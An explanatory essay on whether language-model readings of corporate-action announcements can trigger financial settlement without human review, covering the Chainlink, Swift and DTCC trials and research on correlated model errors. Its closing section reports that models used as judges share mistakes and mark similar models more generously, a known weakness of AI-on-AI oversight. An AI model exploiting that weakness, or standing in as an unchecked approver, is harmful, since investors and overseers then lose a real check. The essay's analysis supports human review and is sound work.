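# Letting language model outputs trigger financial settlement without human review

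## How an announcement becomes a payment

Financial settlement is the transfer of money or assets that discharges an obligation, such as cash for an invoice, shares for a trade or a dividend for a shareholder. Software carries out most settlement using structured records, which are sets of labelled fields such as a date, a ratio and an account number. For decades, people have filled in many of those fields by reading documents and typing. Language models, AI systems that read and write text, can now do the reading. Ledger Insights reported in *DTCC, Swift, Euroclear in blockchain, AI Chainlink trials for corporate actions* that, in recent industry trials, AI turned company announcements into a "unified golden record" that banks' systems and blockchain programs could use. "Golden record" is the industry's name for the version of the facts that other systems accept without checking it again.

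Such a record can move assets before anyone checks it. Whether that is safe depends on how wrong records arise and on who could notice one while the assets can still be recovered.

Corporate actions are a good place to study this. A corporate action is an event, such as a dividend or a share split, that a company announces and that changes what its investors hold or are owed. *Taming corporate actions*, a white paper from the software vendor SLIB, reports more than 60 types and close to a million events a year.

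### One share split, from press release to account

Harrow Mills, an invented company, has shares trading in New York at $80. Its board approves a two-for-one split, so each share becomes two, each worth about half as much. The press release gives three dates. The record date, 3 May, determines whose holdings count. On the payable date, 14 May, the company distributes the new shares. From the ex-date, 17 May, the shares trade at about $40 and buyers no longer get the extra share. A mutual fund that owns 10,000 shares before the split should end up with 20,000, and its holding should still be worth about $800,000.

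Harrow Mills is the issuer. Data vendors collect announcements from thousands of issuers and sell them as feeds. A central securities depository keeps the electronic accounts that hold a whole market's shares. In the United States this is the Depository Trust Company (DTC), part of the DTCC group. The banks and brokers with accounts there are its participants. A custodian, usually a bank, looks after securities for customers such as the fund, and an asset manager decides what the fund buys and sells. The ValueExchange's *The true scale of the challenge* estimates that one typical event involves up to 36 interactions at the issuer's end and more than 110,000 across financial institutions.

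The path from announcement to account has five steps: source document, extraction, authoritative record, automatic action and finality.

The source documents are the press release and the legal notice behind it. Harrow Mills can publish the wrong ratio or date, or an impostor can publish a forgery. The company's staff are best placed to notice either problem, followed by the exchange that lists the shares. Anyone later in the process has little to compare the documents with.

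In extraction, a clerk at a data vendor or a language model turns the prose into fields. The same ratio can arrive as 3/4, 3:4 or 0.75, as the data company GoldenSource points out. Splits carry a more serious risk because the messaging standards for securities have one code for "new shares for old" and another for "additional shares for existing". The Harrow Mills split is 2 for 1 under the first code and 1 for 1 under the second. If the 2 is entered under the second code, holders get two extra shares for each one held, and the fund ends up with 30,000. Every field is well formed and a three-for-one split is ordinary, so a format check would miss the error. Anyone comparing the record with the press release would see it in seconds.

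At the third step, one version becomes the authoritative record. According to DTC's *Distributions Service Guide* (2025), DTC, the depository, takes announcements from issuers, exchanges, paying agents, trustees, participants and data vendors, some of them still on paper. It gives the event an identifier and sends out the ratio and dates before the payable date so that participants can reconcile (compare two records that should agree). DTC can record an incorrect version, or a correction can come late and reach only some recipients. Participants could notice either problem, but a custodian that checks DTC's record against a vendor's feed learns very little if DTC took its data from the same feed.

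The next step is automatic. DTC normally credits split shares on the business day after the ex-date, which here is 18 May. Participants' software multiplies each customer's holding by the ratio and passes the shares on. Where a participant has pledged Harrow Mills shares as security for a loan, the new shares automatically become extra collateral for the lender. The software can apply the ratio twice, credit the wrong account, or work as designed on an incorrect record. If the three-for-one error is only in the custodian's system, the custodian has received 20,000 shares for the fund but credited 30,000, and comparing the two totals would expose the gap. The asset manager might also question why the fund's holding is suddenly worth $1.2 million.

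Finality is the point after which a transfer cannot be undone without the recipient's consent or a court order. If the asset manager sells all 30,000 shares on 18 May, the buyers have paid a fair price and expect delivery the next day. The custodian has to find 10,000 shares that it never held, probably by buying them. People will notice the mistake, but by then they can only make a claim, negotiate or absorb the loss.

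### Why a wrong record is worse than a wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells an investor that the Harrow Mills split is three-for-one. The investor may doubt the answer or look it up, and nothing moves until he or she acts. If the same mistake is in an authoritative record that triggers settlement, no one reads it and has the chance to question it first.

A single announcement is copied many times. In DTCC's *Taking Corporate Action* (2025), Tim Lind, who runs the group's data business, describes one going to about 200 direct participants, each of which could have 10,000 underlying accounts. Inside a firm, the same data feeds trading desks, securities lending, portfolio valuation and index management. A correction has to reach every version, and Lind says there are 50 by the time one legal record reaches the investor.

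Lind concludes instead from those numbers that the versions disagree too often and that the industry wastes fortunes reconciling them. Lind proposes letting everyone query the depository directly, calling it "the source of truth". This proposal has considerable merit, since most of the copying adds nothing except chances to garble the message. But disagreement between copies is one of the ways people find out that a copy is wrong. A single shared record prevents retransmission errors, but it also removes the mismatch that might have alerted somebody to a mistake made before the record was shared.

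DTC, whose record is treated as the source of truth, tells its participants that it does not independently verify the information it passes on or promise that it is accurate or complete, and that daily reconciliation is their sole responsibility. This legal disclaimer does not mean that DTC is careless, but it does mean that the record has authority because everyone is used to relying on it, and that the formal duty to check it lies with the recipients. A recipient whose software acts on the record immediately has accepted that duty without carrying it out. People do check the data upstream. SLIB writes that leading data providers validate millions of data points by hand each year, which is the work a language model would take over.

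### Straight-through processing and the shorter settlement cycle

In straight-through processing, software handles a transaction from start to finish, with no manual step. The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, argued in a rule release that eliminating tools that encourage or require manual processing was essential to cutting risk and cost. The argument is sound for trades between brokers and institutional investors, which the SEC had in mind. Retyping causes errors, and a check remains after the clerk is removed, because each side can submit its own account of the price and quantity, and matching software compares the two before anything settles.

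An announcement comes from a single party. Harrow Mills issues it, and no counterparty holds an independent version of the ratio. The people who used to read the press release and type in the fields sometimes made typing errors, but they were often the only ones in the chain who had looked at the original.

The time to reconsider a trade before it settles is also shrinking. On 28 May 2024, the United States shortened its settlement cycle, the gap between a trade and its settlement, from two business days to one ("T+1"). SIFMA's *Primary Market Transactions under the T+1 Shortened Settlement Cycle* explains that trades from Friday 24 May and Tuesday 28 May therefore both settled on Wednesday 29 May. Canada, Mexico and Argentina switched that same month, according to the FCA, the UK's financial regulator.

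Europe still settles trades in two business days. From 11 October 2027, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025) requires most trades on EU trading venues to settle within one business day, with exemptions for privately negotiated deals and for documented securities loans and repurchase agreements. The UK has chosen the same date, and Switzerland is due to switch that month. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets supervisor, lists 7 December 2026 as the first regulatory deadline, for the messages firms use to allocate and confirm trades. Jakubowski (2026), in *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition*, reported a survey in which 68% of firms still matched some trades by hand.

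These rules affect the Harrow Mills case indirectly, since none of them sets a deadline for checking a press release. Under the old US cycle, shares that the fund sold on 18 May would have left its account on 20 May, so the custodian would have had two nights, instead of the current one, to find that 10,000 of them did not exist.

### Smart contracts, oracles and the point of no return

Some systems settle without an overnight delay. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. Suppose Harrow Mills shares also exist as blockchain tokens, and a smart contract adjusts every holder's balance when the company splits its stock. The contract can use only data already on its blockchain, so it can't look up a press release. It relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts. If the oracle delivers a ratio of three, the contract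 triples every balance, and holders can sell the extra tokens minutes later. An oracle may add an attestation, a signed statement about where the data came from or who confirmed it, but the contract will still execute if the signed data is wrong.

How bad this is depends on when the transfer becomes final. The CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" and adds that it is a legally defined moment. One of the parties can still revoke a provisional transfer. Three kinds of transfer become irrevocable in different ways.

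Whether a bank transfer can be reversed depends on the payment system. Large payments usually go through real-time gross settlement, which settles each payment individually and at once, so the receiving bank can rely on the money immediately. Some slower systems allow limited reversals. Under the rules of the ACH, the US network for payroll and bills, a sender can reverse a duplicate or mistaken payment within five banking days. Outside such a window, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back. The law often requires someone who received money by mistake to return it, but the sender has to recover it from the recipient, who may have spent it.

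Settlement of a securities trade becomes final at a definite point. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2012), for instance, call for finality on the intended day. Credits from corporate actions are easier to reverse. DTC can correct a wrong rate or date after the event by adjusting participants' accounts, on one day's notice if the error is found within 30 days and three days' notice after that. For cash distributions, a paying agent has 90 days to ask for an overpayment back. A depository-wide mistake in the Harrow Mills ratio would therefore be largely reversible between DTC and its participants, but the loss would fall on any broker whose customer had already sold the extra shares and withdrawn the cash.

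A public blockchain has no operator equivalent to DTC. Each block added after a transfer makes a reversal less likely, and some networks also use a voting procedure to declare a block final. Finality takes seconds on some chains and up to about an hour on others. After that, only the holder of the recipient's key can send the assets back. A court can order that person to do so if they can be identified. However, some tokens, including many that represent regulated securities, are designed to let the issuer freeze or reassign them. This allows corrections similar to DTC's adjustment, as long as the tokens remain where the issuer can reach them.

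### Three kinds of wrong record

A source has been misread when the document is correct but the record made from it is wrong. For example, the press release is right, but the 2 was entered under the wrong code. This is the error people usually have in mind when they worry about language models. It is also the easiest to test for, because comparing the record with the original document reveals it, unless whoever compares them misreads the document in the same way.

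An extraction can match the document exactly and still be wrong, because the document may be wrong. Someone may have forged the press release, or the company may have typed "three" instead of "two". However many people carefully read it, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Catching the error takes evidence from outside the document, such as a telephone call to the company or a copy of the board's resolution.

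In the last kind of error, the record has the right ratio and a genuine source, but software uses it wrongly. A custodian's software might apply the split twice, or a trading program might miss the split, treat the fall from $80 to $40 as a crash, and sell. Checking the record against the press release doesn't catch these errors, because both are correct. It helps to check the result against something independent of the record, for example by comparing shares credited with shares held. A hard limit also helps. This is a ceiling in the software that the person or program giving the order cannot override.

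These types of error sometimes overlap. If Harrow Mills had announced "two new shares for each share held", a reader could reasonably have interpreted it in two ways, and a mistake could be blamed on either the source or the reading. The distinction still matters when a firm decides what to spend its money on. A more accurate language model will misread fewer sources, but it won't stop custody software from running the same split twice, and it will still pass the details of a forged press release to the payment system, with fewer transcription errors.

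## Corporate-action records written by language models: the Chainlink, Swift and DTCC trials

Chainlink, whose oracle network supplies blockchains with outside data, has run the most ambitious public trials of language models writing corporate-action records. Eight institutions joined the first trial, which reported in October 2024. They included Euroclear, a European depository group, and Swift, the network that carries banks' payment and securities messages. The second trial, in September 2025, had 24 institutions, including DTCC. Chainlink wrote the reports on both trials and sells the platform they used. Both trials ended once a record was delivered, and neither report describes any shares or cash moving because of one.

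### Phase 1: three models that had to agree

Chainlink's *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains* describes the first design. Software converted each announcement into plain text. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) identified the type of event, then filled in the fields specified in a prompt written for that type. For the Harrow Mills split, each model would have returned the issuer, the security, the ratio and the dates.

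Chainlink's network consists of nodes, which are computers run by separate operators, and every node gave the document to all three models. A node accepted the result only if the three outputs matched completely. The nodes then compared their results and, if they agreed, the network signed the record and published it on a blockchain. Chainlink required unanimity because it preferred getting no answer to getting a doubtful one.

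Comparing models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, while comparing nodes can expose a model that answers differently from one request to the next or an operator who tampers with the result. But adding nodes doesn't add models, because every node queries the same three. The models also all work from the same converted text, so if the conversion scrambled a table, every model on every node would get the scrambled version.

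According to the final report, the models agreed on all fixed-income events and disagreed on 7.2% of equity events. Chainlink traces the disagreement to a Vodafone dividend, which the company had announced inside a 51-page earnings report. Most announcements are a few pages long at most, and earnings reports also contain tables and images that are harder for the models to read. The network published a flag for manual review, as Chainlink intended when it required the models to be unanimous.

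These percentages rest on very few events. The report lists 13 equity events from ten issuers and eight fixed-income events. One disagreement in 13 would be 7.7% and one in 14 would be 7.1%, so the 7.2% doesn't quite fit the list, and Chainlink doesn't give the count behind it. The perfect fixed-income score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the models disagreed on a quarter of all such events, they would still agree on all eight about one time in ten. The eight events are also closer to four tests, because they consist of an interest payment and a final repayment from each of four bond documents.

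Chainlink also reports that hallucinations, meaning details a model makes up, were the most common source of mismatches, and that some models, which it doesn't name, did better than others. This suggests there was more than one mismatch, so presumably the models also disagreed during development in ways that the results leave out. Chainlink also doesn't say whether it wrote the prompts using the same documents it tested them on, which would make the results look better than they should.

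More importantly, Chainlink published no score against a set of correct answers. The 7.2% figure measures how often the models disagreed, but models can agree on something false, and nobody outside the trial knows how many of the agreed records were right. The result is also old, because all three models came out more than two years ago and their makers have since replaced them. Current models would probably have much less trouble with a 51-page earnings report.

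### Phase 2: an institution signs the record

Chainlink added people to the process for the second trial. *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing With the Chainlink Platform, Blockchains, and AI* describes a longer sequence of steps, which the Harrow Mills press release can again illustrate.

Software takes in the PDF, identifies its jurisdiction and assigns it a tracking number. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm that they have the same PDF, but not that the PDF is genuine, because a forged press release would also get a valid hash.

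Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families then fill in the fields of a corporate action notification in ISO 20022, a message standard that banks' systems can read. The network now compares the answers field by field, and whoever configures the network chooses the supermajority, the share of answers that must match. If two models give the Harrow Mills ratio as 2 for 1 and the third gives 1 for 1, a two-thirds threshold accepts 2 for 1, while a unanimity rule rejects the field. As before, each node does this separately and the nodes have to agree.

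The network writes the resulting record to DTCC's blockchain and one other, with the status "unconfirmed". Someone at an attestor, an institution permitted to vouch for the data, then opens the record on a web page, inspects the critical fields and where each came from, and signs. The signature causes a smart contract to change the status to "confirmed". The attestor could be a depository or a transfer agent, the firm that keeps a company's list of shareholders. Data contributors, such as exchanges and issuing agents, can supply fields that the announcement left out, including record dates and market deadlines.

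When the record's status changes, other software copies the record to more blockchains, converts it into a Swift message and sends it to financial institutions. Nobody else has to approve it. The attestor is therefore the last person in Chainlink's design to look at the record, and each recipient decides how to handle the message. One custodian might queue it for a clerk, while another's software might credit the shares immediately.

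Chainlink illustrates the process with a diagram of an invented two-for-one split, in which the record matches the press release on every date. But the record date is a Saturday, and the ex-date falls 13 days before the payable date, whereas US exchanges normally set the ex-date one business day after the payable date for a split this large. The diagram isn't evidence about the trial, but an attestor who compared this record with the press release would find no discrepancy, and would need to know the market's conventions to question the dates.

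Despite the diagram, Chainlink postpones stock splits to a third phase, saying they require more interpretation from the models and more flexible thresholds. That's a little surprising, since the first phase's list included four stock splits.

### What "100% data accuracy" measures

Chainlink's report states that Phase 2 delivered records at "100% data accuracy" and credits the attestors and contributors. Chainlink (2024), a list of bank projects that the company has kept updating since that year, is more precise. It applies the 100% to confirmed records, which an institution has already reviewed, filled in where necessary and signed. The figure therefore describes the combined work of the models and the people who reviewed their output.

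A firm deciding whether to remove the human attestors would want to know how often they corrected the models' records. If they corrected one record in 1,000, they contributed little, but if they corrected one in 20, settling on unconfirmed records would be reckless. Chainlink doesn't publish the correction rate, the number of events, or an independent set of correct records to check against.

Without an answer key, the claim may also be circular. The attestor's signature confirms a record, and presumably the record is counted as accurate because it was signed. Any error the attestor missed would then count as a correct answer, and people who review mostly correct output do miss errors.

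The report separately gives agreement between models as 100% of events, while Chainlink's list of projects and PostTrade360's *Costly corporate actions come under scrutiny in Chainlink's initiative* both give it as "nearly 100%". Perhaps one figure counts events and the other counts fields. We can't compare either figure with the Phase 1 result, because the rule for agreement had changed. If one model's output differs from the others, the document fails under unanimity but can pass under a two-thirds threshold. Chainlink doesn't say which thresholds it used, so the improvement could have come from better models, easier documents or a looser rule.

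Requiring a signature before distribution is a much stronger control than anything in Phase 1, and keeping "unconfirmed" as a visible status gives recipients a simple rule for when not to pay. The trial also processed announcements in Spanish and Chinese, an advance for firms that hold securities in dozens of markets. But the results don't show that the models would have been safe without the signature.

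### Identifiers that the announcement did not contain

One accuracy claim in the Phase 2 report concerns the models alone. Announcements often leave out the ISIN, a 12-character code that identifies a security worldwide. Chainlink reports that the models could infer missing ISINs and that "in all test cases" they agreed on an accurate answer. It doesn't report how many cases it tested or how the models got the codes. They might have memorized them in training or worked them out from other material in the prompt.

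When a model supplies an ISIN that the announcement doesn't contain, it is no longer extracting the code, and an attestor has to check it against another source. Software can catch most typing errors, because the last character of an ISIN is a check digit. But it will accept a genuine code that belongs to the wrong security, such as the company's other class of shares, or a code that its shares had before a reverse split. A record with the correct dividend amount and dates could then send the payment to the wrong holders.

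In *Can AI really understand corporate actions?*, Choudhary quotes Adam Cottingham, a product manager at the software company SmartStream. Cottingham thinks the risk of AI in this process is that it will end up "making incorrect data look clean", rather than that data will be dirty or incomplete. For example, a wrong but plausible ISIN doesn't hold up a payment, whereas an empty ISIN field holds it up until someone fills it in.

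It's not obvious why a language model should supply the ISIN. Databases of securities already exist, and Chainlink's first report recommended connecting one. The contributor role in Phase 2 also allows an exchange or issuing agent to supply the code from its own records. If a model suggests an ISIN, the record could label it as inferred, and payment software could be set to wait until someone has checked it against a registry.

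### How small error rates add up

An announcement is usable only if all of its critical fields are right. Suppose there are 12 of them and a model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, with errors independent across fields. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.995^12, or about 94.2%, so about 58 in every 1,000 announcements would have at least one error. If the same rate held across the nearly one million events a year that SLIB reports, around 58,000 records would be wrong.

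The same calculation for other assumed accuracies gives:

| Accuracy of each field | Announcements per 1,000 with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 12 |
| 99.5% | 58 |
| 95% | 460 |
| 90% | 718 |

The last two rows are based on S&P Global's *Unlocking efficiency in Corporate Actions Data Management with Automated Document Extraction* (2025). S&P, a large data vendor, advertises 90–95% accuracy for a system that chooses between a language model and a conventional rule-based program for each document. S&P doesn't define accuracy. If the figure refers to fields, roughly half to three-quarters of 12-field announcements would contain an error. If it refers to whole announcements, 50 to 100 per 1,000 would contain one. In either case, S&P's customers would need to verify each record against the source document, which they can open from the record.

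In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult documents, as the Vodafone case suggests. In the extreme case, if a model got every field wrong in a few announcements and made no mistakes elsewhere, 99.5% accuracy would mean only five bad announcements per 1,000. Clustering helps a firm that can recognise the difficult documents in advance, because it can send 51-page earnings reports to a person and automate one-page dividend notices.

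The arithmetic also shows why a supermajority rule is more appealing than unanimity. With three models reading 12 fields each, there are 36 chances for a mismatch, and a unanimity rule would send about 165 of every 1,000 announcements to a person. Accepting any two matching answers would send almost none, and fewer than one in 1,000 would go out wrong. These figures assume that the models' mistakes are independent.

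### Speed, cost and the case for keeping people

Chainlink argues that the current process is slow and wastes effort. Confirmed data takes 24 to 48 hours to reach asset managers through their custodians, and 75% of market participants recheck it by hand, mostly repeating one another's work. If one institution with proper authority confirmed the record at the start, everyone else could use it within minutes. PostTrade360 reports an estimate that the industry could save tens of billions of dollars a year.

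The duplication is real, but the savings are hard to estimate. Chainlink cites DTCC for an annual global cost of $58 billion and Citi for an average cost of $34 million per event. At that average, $58 billion would cover about 1,700 events, and there are close to a million, so the two figures must measure different things. Firms also save money only if they stop rechecking, and neither report identifies a firm that did. Chainlink doesn't say how long the attestors' reviews took, so we don't know how much of the delay would return once humans had a queue of records to sign.

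Other companies in the business want to keep people involved for longer. Dirk Löscher, head of custody and investor solutions at Clearstream, another European depository group, told Choudhary that the right approach is "controlled augmentation". In the near term, AI would extract information, prepare the event data and flag exceptions for staff. Löscher expects the more rule-based work to become highly automated over time, but wants humans to oversee decisions in complex cases. Clearstream has started automating asset servicing events, beginning with companies' offers to buy back their securities.

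Cottingham of SmartStream draws a line for AI "between helping an operational user think and being allowed to decide". The model reads the document, and fixed rules determine what each investor is owed. Staff validate the model's output, which takes seconds if they can trace a value to its source. If they can't, Cottingham warns, AI "merely relocates the manual re-checking".

LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company and a major data vendor, takes a similar view in *Untangling corporate actions data complexity*, an article it paid for. Hundreds of specialist analysts do most of its data extraction, and the company was still piloting AI when the article appeared. Fausto Marseglia, an LSEG product head, believes analysts will still have to oversee and validate the data once AI is part of the workflow. These companies have commercial reasons to say so, since LSEG, for example, sells validated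 data. Chainlink has a commercial interest too, because it sells the infrastructure for replacing much of the validation.

The two camps are closer in practice than in their slogans, since Phase 2 had a person sign every record. They disagree mostly about how many firms should check the same event. Deciding which events the remaining people should review is harder. SmartStream and LSEG both see AI as a way to direct staff towards the riskiest cases. That is sensible when the workload is too big to review in full, but incorrect records that look routine then get the least attention. The Harrow Mills record with the 2 under the wrong code would be one of them.

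LSEG releases updates every 15 minutes, and Paul Barnes, its director of corporate actions, says it reports partial information without waiting for the rest. Partial information is useful to a trader who can read "details to follow", but it's risky for software that pays on the first version it receives, unless each version carries a status like Chainlink's "unconfirmed" and the software withholds payment while that status applies.

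### What is in production by December 2026

Chainlink calls the Phase 2 system "production-grade", which describes how it was built, not whether anyone relies on it. The Block's *Chainlink integrates Swift messaging to streamline tokenized fund workflows with UBS* calls the same project a pilot, and Ledger Insights calls it a trial. Chainlink's list of projects includes work from the summer of 2026, but no third phase of the corporate-actions project or live service based on it.

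Other firms use language models commercially to extract corporate-action data, with people checking the results. S&P has added such extraction to its corporate-actions workflow, and Choudhary reported in July 2026 that Clearstream and SmartStream were moving beyond proofs of concept. The consultancy Sia (2026) built a proof of concept for events that require investors to make a choice, using sample announcements from members of SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association.

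DTCC has written about AI mainly as a possible way to improve its process. Its *Redefining Asset Servicing Through Innovation* describes documents that arrive by email and need manual entry, and introduces a standardised platform for collecting announcements directly from their source. This is arguably a better solution than a model that is better at reading the documents. If Harrow Mills entered the ratio in a clearly labelled field, nobody would have to extract it from prose, although the company could still enter the wrong number.

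DTCC has also put a different technology into production, which is easy to confuse with the one used in the trials. DTCC (2026) announced that more than 30 firms took part in real trades on 15 July 2026 using blockchain tokens that represent securities held at DTC. *DTCC launches tokenisation service* (Asset Servicing Times) reported in October that the service had opened, and *DTCC Tokenization Service Considers Adding Functionality* (Basar, 2026) reported on 1 December that major financial firms were starting to use it. DTCC's announcement of the trades does not mention language models, and converting a share into a token doesn't require software to interpret a press release.

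The same goes for DTCC's Collateral AppChain, a platform for managing the assets that firms pledge as security. In May, DTCC (2026) announced that the platform would use Chainlink's software for prices, valuations and margin calculations, and that it expected to go live in the fourth quarter. Part of that software, the Chainlink Runtime Environment, also coordinated the language models in Phase 2, which probably explains some of the confusion. But the Runtime Environment is a general tool for connecting systems, and DTCC's description of the collateral platform includes no language model. The more recent plan by Chainlink (2026) to connect financial institutions to Swift's own blockchain ledger is not a launch of the corporate-actions system either.

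The two lines of work could still converge. Sergey Nazarov, Chainlink's co-founder, said in a statement carried by CFOtech UK that the industry must solve corporate actions on blockchains before tokenised public shares can scale. If it does so with records extracted by language models, a wrong ratio could go directly from the record to investors' balances.

### Who pays if a confirmed record is wrong

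Suppose an attestor signs the three-for-one version of the Harrow Mills split, and the custodian has to buy the 10,000 missing shares for $400,000. The custodian might blame the attestor for signing, the model's developer for the misreading, or Chainlink for the design of the process. All three might reply that the custodian should have reconciled its holdings.

Chainlink declared liability out of scope in Phase 1 and suggested that cryptographic proofs or certificates might reduce the concern. A signature helps establish who confirmed what and when, but not who owes the $400,000. In Phase 2, Chainlink had institutions confirm the records and left "liability assignment" for Phase 3. It has not published a third phase, so the question remains publicly unresolved, though individual firms may have settled it in private contracts.

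Liability for errors may also be one of the harder obstacles to adoption. A depository that signs records for the whole market could be liable for enormous losses, while most of the savings would go to the firms that no longer have to check the records. The depository would therefore have strong reason to attach a disclaimer like DTC's current one, which makes recipients responsible for verification. A prudent custodian would then keep its own reviewers, and much of the duplicated work that Chainlink wants to eliminate would remain.

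## Whether agreement between several models shows that a record is right

The argument for having several models read the same announcement depends on their errors being independent, meaning that knowing one model is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. If so, the chance that every model gets a field wrong is the product of their separate error rates, which shrinks quickly as models are added.

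Suppose three models each misread 2% of fields. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same field in 0.02³ of cases, or 0.8 in 100,000, and even then they might give different wrong values. One model alone would misread 2,000 in 100,000. Requiring all three to agree means a person has to check every field that any model misreads, which is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9% of fields.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors come from causes that mislead all three, such as a garbled table or a sentence with two meanings. These causes affect 0.2% of fields, so all three models are wrong on about 200 fields in 100,000.

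| Per 100,000 fields | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 0.8 | about 200 |
| Models disagree, so a person looks | about 5,900 | about 5,300 |

A firm whose models shared these errors would see slightly fewer disagreements than a firm whose models didn't, and could easily mistake this for better accuracy. Adding more models wouldn't help, because ten models with the same source of error would still be wrong on the same 200 fields.

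Unanimity is still useful here, since 200 wrong fields are far better than 2,000. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed tenth. How often separately built systems fail together has to be measured, and engineers were studying it decades before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

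In one experiment, students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

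Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the paper's model, which assumes that programs fail independently, implies about 126. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

Many of the shared failures came from subtle geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so the students can't all have learned them from the same teacher.

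Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the technique, and three former students objected that the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from a casual classroom exercise, that the testing was inadequate, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that UCLA's own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can still make two programs fail together, which is what matters when they vote. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis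 that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger argument, although the objection about size has some merit. Their programs averaged about 550 lines, and they had said themselves that the result might not extend to other applications. Their reply also includes evidence that voting helps. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40. Judging by the individual programs' records, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million if the failures had been independent.

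Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Using the original specification, they accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle around three points. A few others failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Voting again helped, reducing average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, but the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

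*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs raised the proportion that passed every test from 88% to 90%, which was 43% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem permits. If models that read announcements also fail together more often on unusual cases, their agreement will be least informative about unusual events, when a firm most needs a second opinion.

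### Language models tend to choose the same wrong answer

Studies of models' answers are more relevant to records than studies of programming, because writing a program is quite different from reading a press release. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were correlated too.

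Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

This measure suits the problem of checking records, because comparing two models' answers reveals an error when they are wrong in different ways but not when they are wrong in the same way. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably cluster on them as well. The results therefore don't show that language models are unusually alike, but the reason for a shared mistake matters little to a custodian who has paid out on it.

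Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different complication, which is that two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is (0.900 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full version also accounts for the probability that each model assigns to every option.

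By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The researchers also had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the effect remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This result is a concern for any firm that has one model extract a record and a second model approve it.

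Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave 400 pairs of answers to three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and had them pick the better answer in each pair. The models were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

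The researchers convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For these three models, with a correlation of 0.56, it is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly better than their average of 92%. On another 300 pairs, which were much harder for the models, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average of 71%.

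Adding weaker models made the errors less alike. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges on the first set of pairs, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the small models made many more mistakes, so the majority of all eleven was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models.

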